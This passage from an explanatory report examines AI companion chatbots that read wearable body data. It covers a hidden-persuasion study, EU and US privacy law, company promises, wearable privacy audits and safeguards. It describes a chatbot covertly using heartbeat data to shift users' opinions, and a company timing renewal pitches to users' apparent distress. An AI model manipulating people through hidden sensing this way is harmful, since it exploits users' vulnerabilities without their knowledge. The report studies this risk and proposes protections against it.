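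With 24 participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain. Disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have rated the later conversations as less persuasive because they were tired of arguing. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two hidden conversations, because their order varied from person to person. The researchers asked about opinions straight after each conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

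A more serious problem is that the model received the body data together with instructions to use them. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. The model therefore usually needed both for its replies to change visibly, but the data may not have had to be accurate. Any set of numbers, with an instruction to read the person's mood, might have made it ask fewer questions and sound more certain.

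Researchers could test this by giving the model the same instructions with another person's heartbeat data. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its advantage would come from the prompt, and collecting the user's own heartbeat data would have reduced their privacy without making the chatbot more persuasive.

If real data do help, the weak agreement between bodily signals and feelings offers little protection against manipulation. A researcher who wants to know whether Anna feels better needs a reading that is accurate for her, but a company that wants more subscription renewals can use a signal that is usually wrong about individuals, as long as using it slightly raises sales across a million users. The company might learn, for instance, to mention the renewal late in the evening when a user's pulse suggests that they are upset.

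Telling people about the sensing may not be enough either. One participant who knew about it still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The study found no significant change in how the data affected opinions after disclosure, but it was too small to rule one out.

### What the law covers

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information that reveals a person's physical or mental health as a special category, which companies may process only if an exception applies. Apps usually rely on explicit consent, which the user can withdraw. Another exception covers scientific research with suitable safeguards. The re-identification results matter because truly anonymous data fall outside the law, but a dataset isn't anonymous if the company can still pick a person out of it.

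The EU's AI Act restricts inferring emotions from biometric data. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among the banned practices, and the ban has applied since February 2025. An employer therefore can't use a companion app to monitor how its staff feel, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk and carries duties such as risk management and human oversight.

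Those duties have been delayed. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone parts of the Act, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems. The Act's transparency rules took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. They include a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them, so a commercial chatbot in Europe could not legally copy the hidden half of *Sensed but Not Told*.

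Two gaps remain. The Act distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and a company could argue that its "stress" score measures a physical state. The Act also bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and shifting someone's opinion on the cost of living by half a point probably falls short of that. The GDPR may change too. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes amendments to it in the Commission's wider package of November 2025.

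American law protects health data based more on who holds the data than on what the data reveal. The main health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that work for them. It generally doesn't bind a smart-ring maker or a chatbot company that deals directly with the public. HIPAA can therefore protect a heart-rate reading in a hospital's files but not the same reading in an app. When patients copy their own medical records into a chatbot, HIPAA doesn't cover the copy. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that break their privacy promises, and it requires many health apps to tell users about breaches.

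Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act to fill this gap, and its main provisions took effect in March 2024. The act covers vital signs and also health information that a company infers from other data, which would include a guess about pregnancy. Companies need consent to collect such data, separate consent to share them, and signed authorisation to sell them. Users can have their data deleted, and they can sue. But a company doesn't need consent for data necessary to provide a service the user asked for. The maker of an AI companion linked to a ring could argue that monitoring the user's heart is the service, so it doesn't need consent.

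### What companies promise

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and let users connect Apple Health and medical records to it. The company said it would keep these conversations separate from other chats and not use them to train its foundation models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced similar connections the same month. It said users had to opt in and could disconnect at any time, and that it would not train on their health data.

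These promises are useful, but they mostly cover training. The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* only had to read the data during the conversation, which a health connection allows an assistant to do. A user worried about persuasion would want a promise that the assistant won't use body data to sell them anything or keep them talking.

Wearable makers are the first to hold users' physiological records. *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) rated the privacy policies of 17 makers on 24 criteria. It rated 76% of them "high risk" for failing to report properly on requests for user data from governments and others, 59% for how they notify people of breaches, 41% for default privacy settings, and 24% for data deletion. Most did well on letting users see their own data. On a scale from 24 (lowest risk) to 72, total scores ranged from 33 for Google to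 60 for Xiaomi.

The audit covers companies' written policies, not their practices, and it used the global versions, so Europeans may have stronger rights than it suggests. Few users will have read these policies, which averaged 6,113 words and would take about 25 minutes each. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* cites a survey of 106 users in which 53% didn't know how their device handled their data.

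Oura's privacy policy had only two high-risk ratings, but once a user lets a chatbot fetch a copy of the ring's data, the chatbot company's policy, not Oura's, governs that copy.

### Is the measure worth its cost?

The less a physiological signal adds to what people can report themselves, the harder it is to justify collecting it. European law contains a version of this proportionality argument, since it allows companies to collect only the data they need for their stated purpose. If the purpose is to find out whether users feel less stressed, asking them works better than using a watch's stress score and avoids collecting data that could reveal a pregnancy.

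A physiological signal can still be useful if it agrees only weakly with self-report. One that agreed perfectly would add nothing, because researchers could just ask people. A signal is worth collecting when it measures something else that matters and that people can't report well. Sleep duration qualifies, since people are bad at estimating how long they slept. Recording heart rate in every conversation isn't justified yet, because nobody knows whether a faster or slower pulse during a chat is good or bad for the person.

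The same reasoning can reduce how much data researchers collect for the measures they keep. For the model trial of a companion app, they need only four two-week stretches of sleep data, or 56 nights instead of more than a year. Participants don't strictly need to wear the ring during the day. Daytime activity would help explain a result, but it isn't an outcome, and movement is among the most identifying signals.

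Defenders of bodily measures can reasonably reply to the proportionality argument that a trial with a few hundred volunteers is very different from monitoring millions of customers. The volunteers agree to a particular study with an end date, an ethics committee reviews it, and everyone who later uses the app benefits from the answer. In the pregnancy example, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 35 false flags among the 712 people in the model trial and 490,000 among ten million customers. The trial may also make wider monitoring unnecessary, because if it shows that the companion doesn't affect sleep, the company has no reason to track the sleep of all its customers.

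This reply is right about scale but too confident about research. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) describes repeated leaks from one of the world's best-known research collections, with data on half a million volunteers. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to plan for data sharing, and Nebeker and colleagues point out that participants can't control what happens to their data once it is shared, even if they understood the risk when they signed. A trial's data can also remain for decades after the trial ends.

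A clearer distinction is between measuring users and letting the AI read the measurements. Researchers can compare the sleep of people who use an AI companion without giving the companion any of the sleep data. The trial then poses a risk to privacy, but the companion cannot use the measurements to manipulate users. MEM-STRESS could not separate measurement from access because it tested whether a chatbot works better when it can read physiological data.

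### Safeguards

Processing data on the device is the most promising safeguard for a trial. A movement sensor that takes 50 readings a second in three directions produces 4.3 million numbers in an eight-hour night, but the model trial needs only the hours of sleep. If the phone calculates that figure and sends nothing else, a leak of the trial's data can't expose anyone's gait.

Sending only summaries protects people's identities much better than it protects sensitive facts about them. Erturk and colleagues detected pregnancy from hourly summaries. Even a simple model that used weekly averages and their spread, along with age, sex and body mass index, ranked a pregnant week above a non-pregnant week 80% of the time. Summaries therefore have to include few measures as well as cover long periods, such as one sleep total a night, which reveals far less than 27 measures an hour.

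Summaries also have scientific drawbacks. Without the detailed data, other researchers can't repeat the analysis, and a trial has no protection when a company changes its formula. The sensible compromise is to keep detailed data in an archive open only to approved researchers, under agreements that forbid them to identify anyone. Nebeker and colleagues recommend this, but they note that most such agreements have no way to enforce that rule, and that the penalty tends to be a loss of funding, which does little to deter people who don't depend on the funder.

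The experts whom Dongre and colleagues interviewed wanted users to be able to delete both detected stress events and sensitive conversations. Deletion is worth having, but it removes only the copies the company can find, and it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. A promise to delete is therefore much stronger when the company also promises not to train on the data.

*Sensed but Not Told* proposes three protections against hidden persuasion. An indicator should show when the chatbot is receiving body data. Users should be able to turn off the body data and keep the service, and doing so should remove the instructions as well as the signals. The system should also log which signals the model received and when, so that outsiders can check. The log is probably the most useful of the three, because an indicator can't show what the model does with the data. It is also another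 sensitive record to protect, so it should note that the model received a heart-rate figure without storing the figure.

If the company that sells the app runs the trial, it needs to keep research strictly separate from product work. Otherwise, its marketing team could use lonely volunteers' sleep data to find people who are awake at three in the morning. An outside university can hold the data and give the company only the results for each group.

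### Who is left out

Letting people freely refuse measurement changes who gets measured, and so does the price of a watch. The volunteers in Apple's study all owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that women, older adults and racial and ethnic minorities were underrepresented. A companion trial that recruited only people with wearables would miss many isolated older people.

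Researchers can lend out devices to reach a wider range of people, as the US research programme All of Us did. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* describes Fitbit data from more than 59,000 participants. But lending devices won't bring in people who don't want to be tracked. People who are hiding a pregnancy, use illegal drugs or worry about what their insurer might learn have good reasons to refuse, and their experience of an AI companion may well differ from other people's.

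The model trial can include people who decline the ring, because its main outcome is a loneliness questionnaire that needs no sensor. The researchers could check whether the app's effect on loneliness was the same in people with and without a ring. The sleep comparison would need more people to make up for the refusals. If 30% declined the ring, each group would have to grow from 178 to 255.
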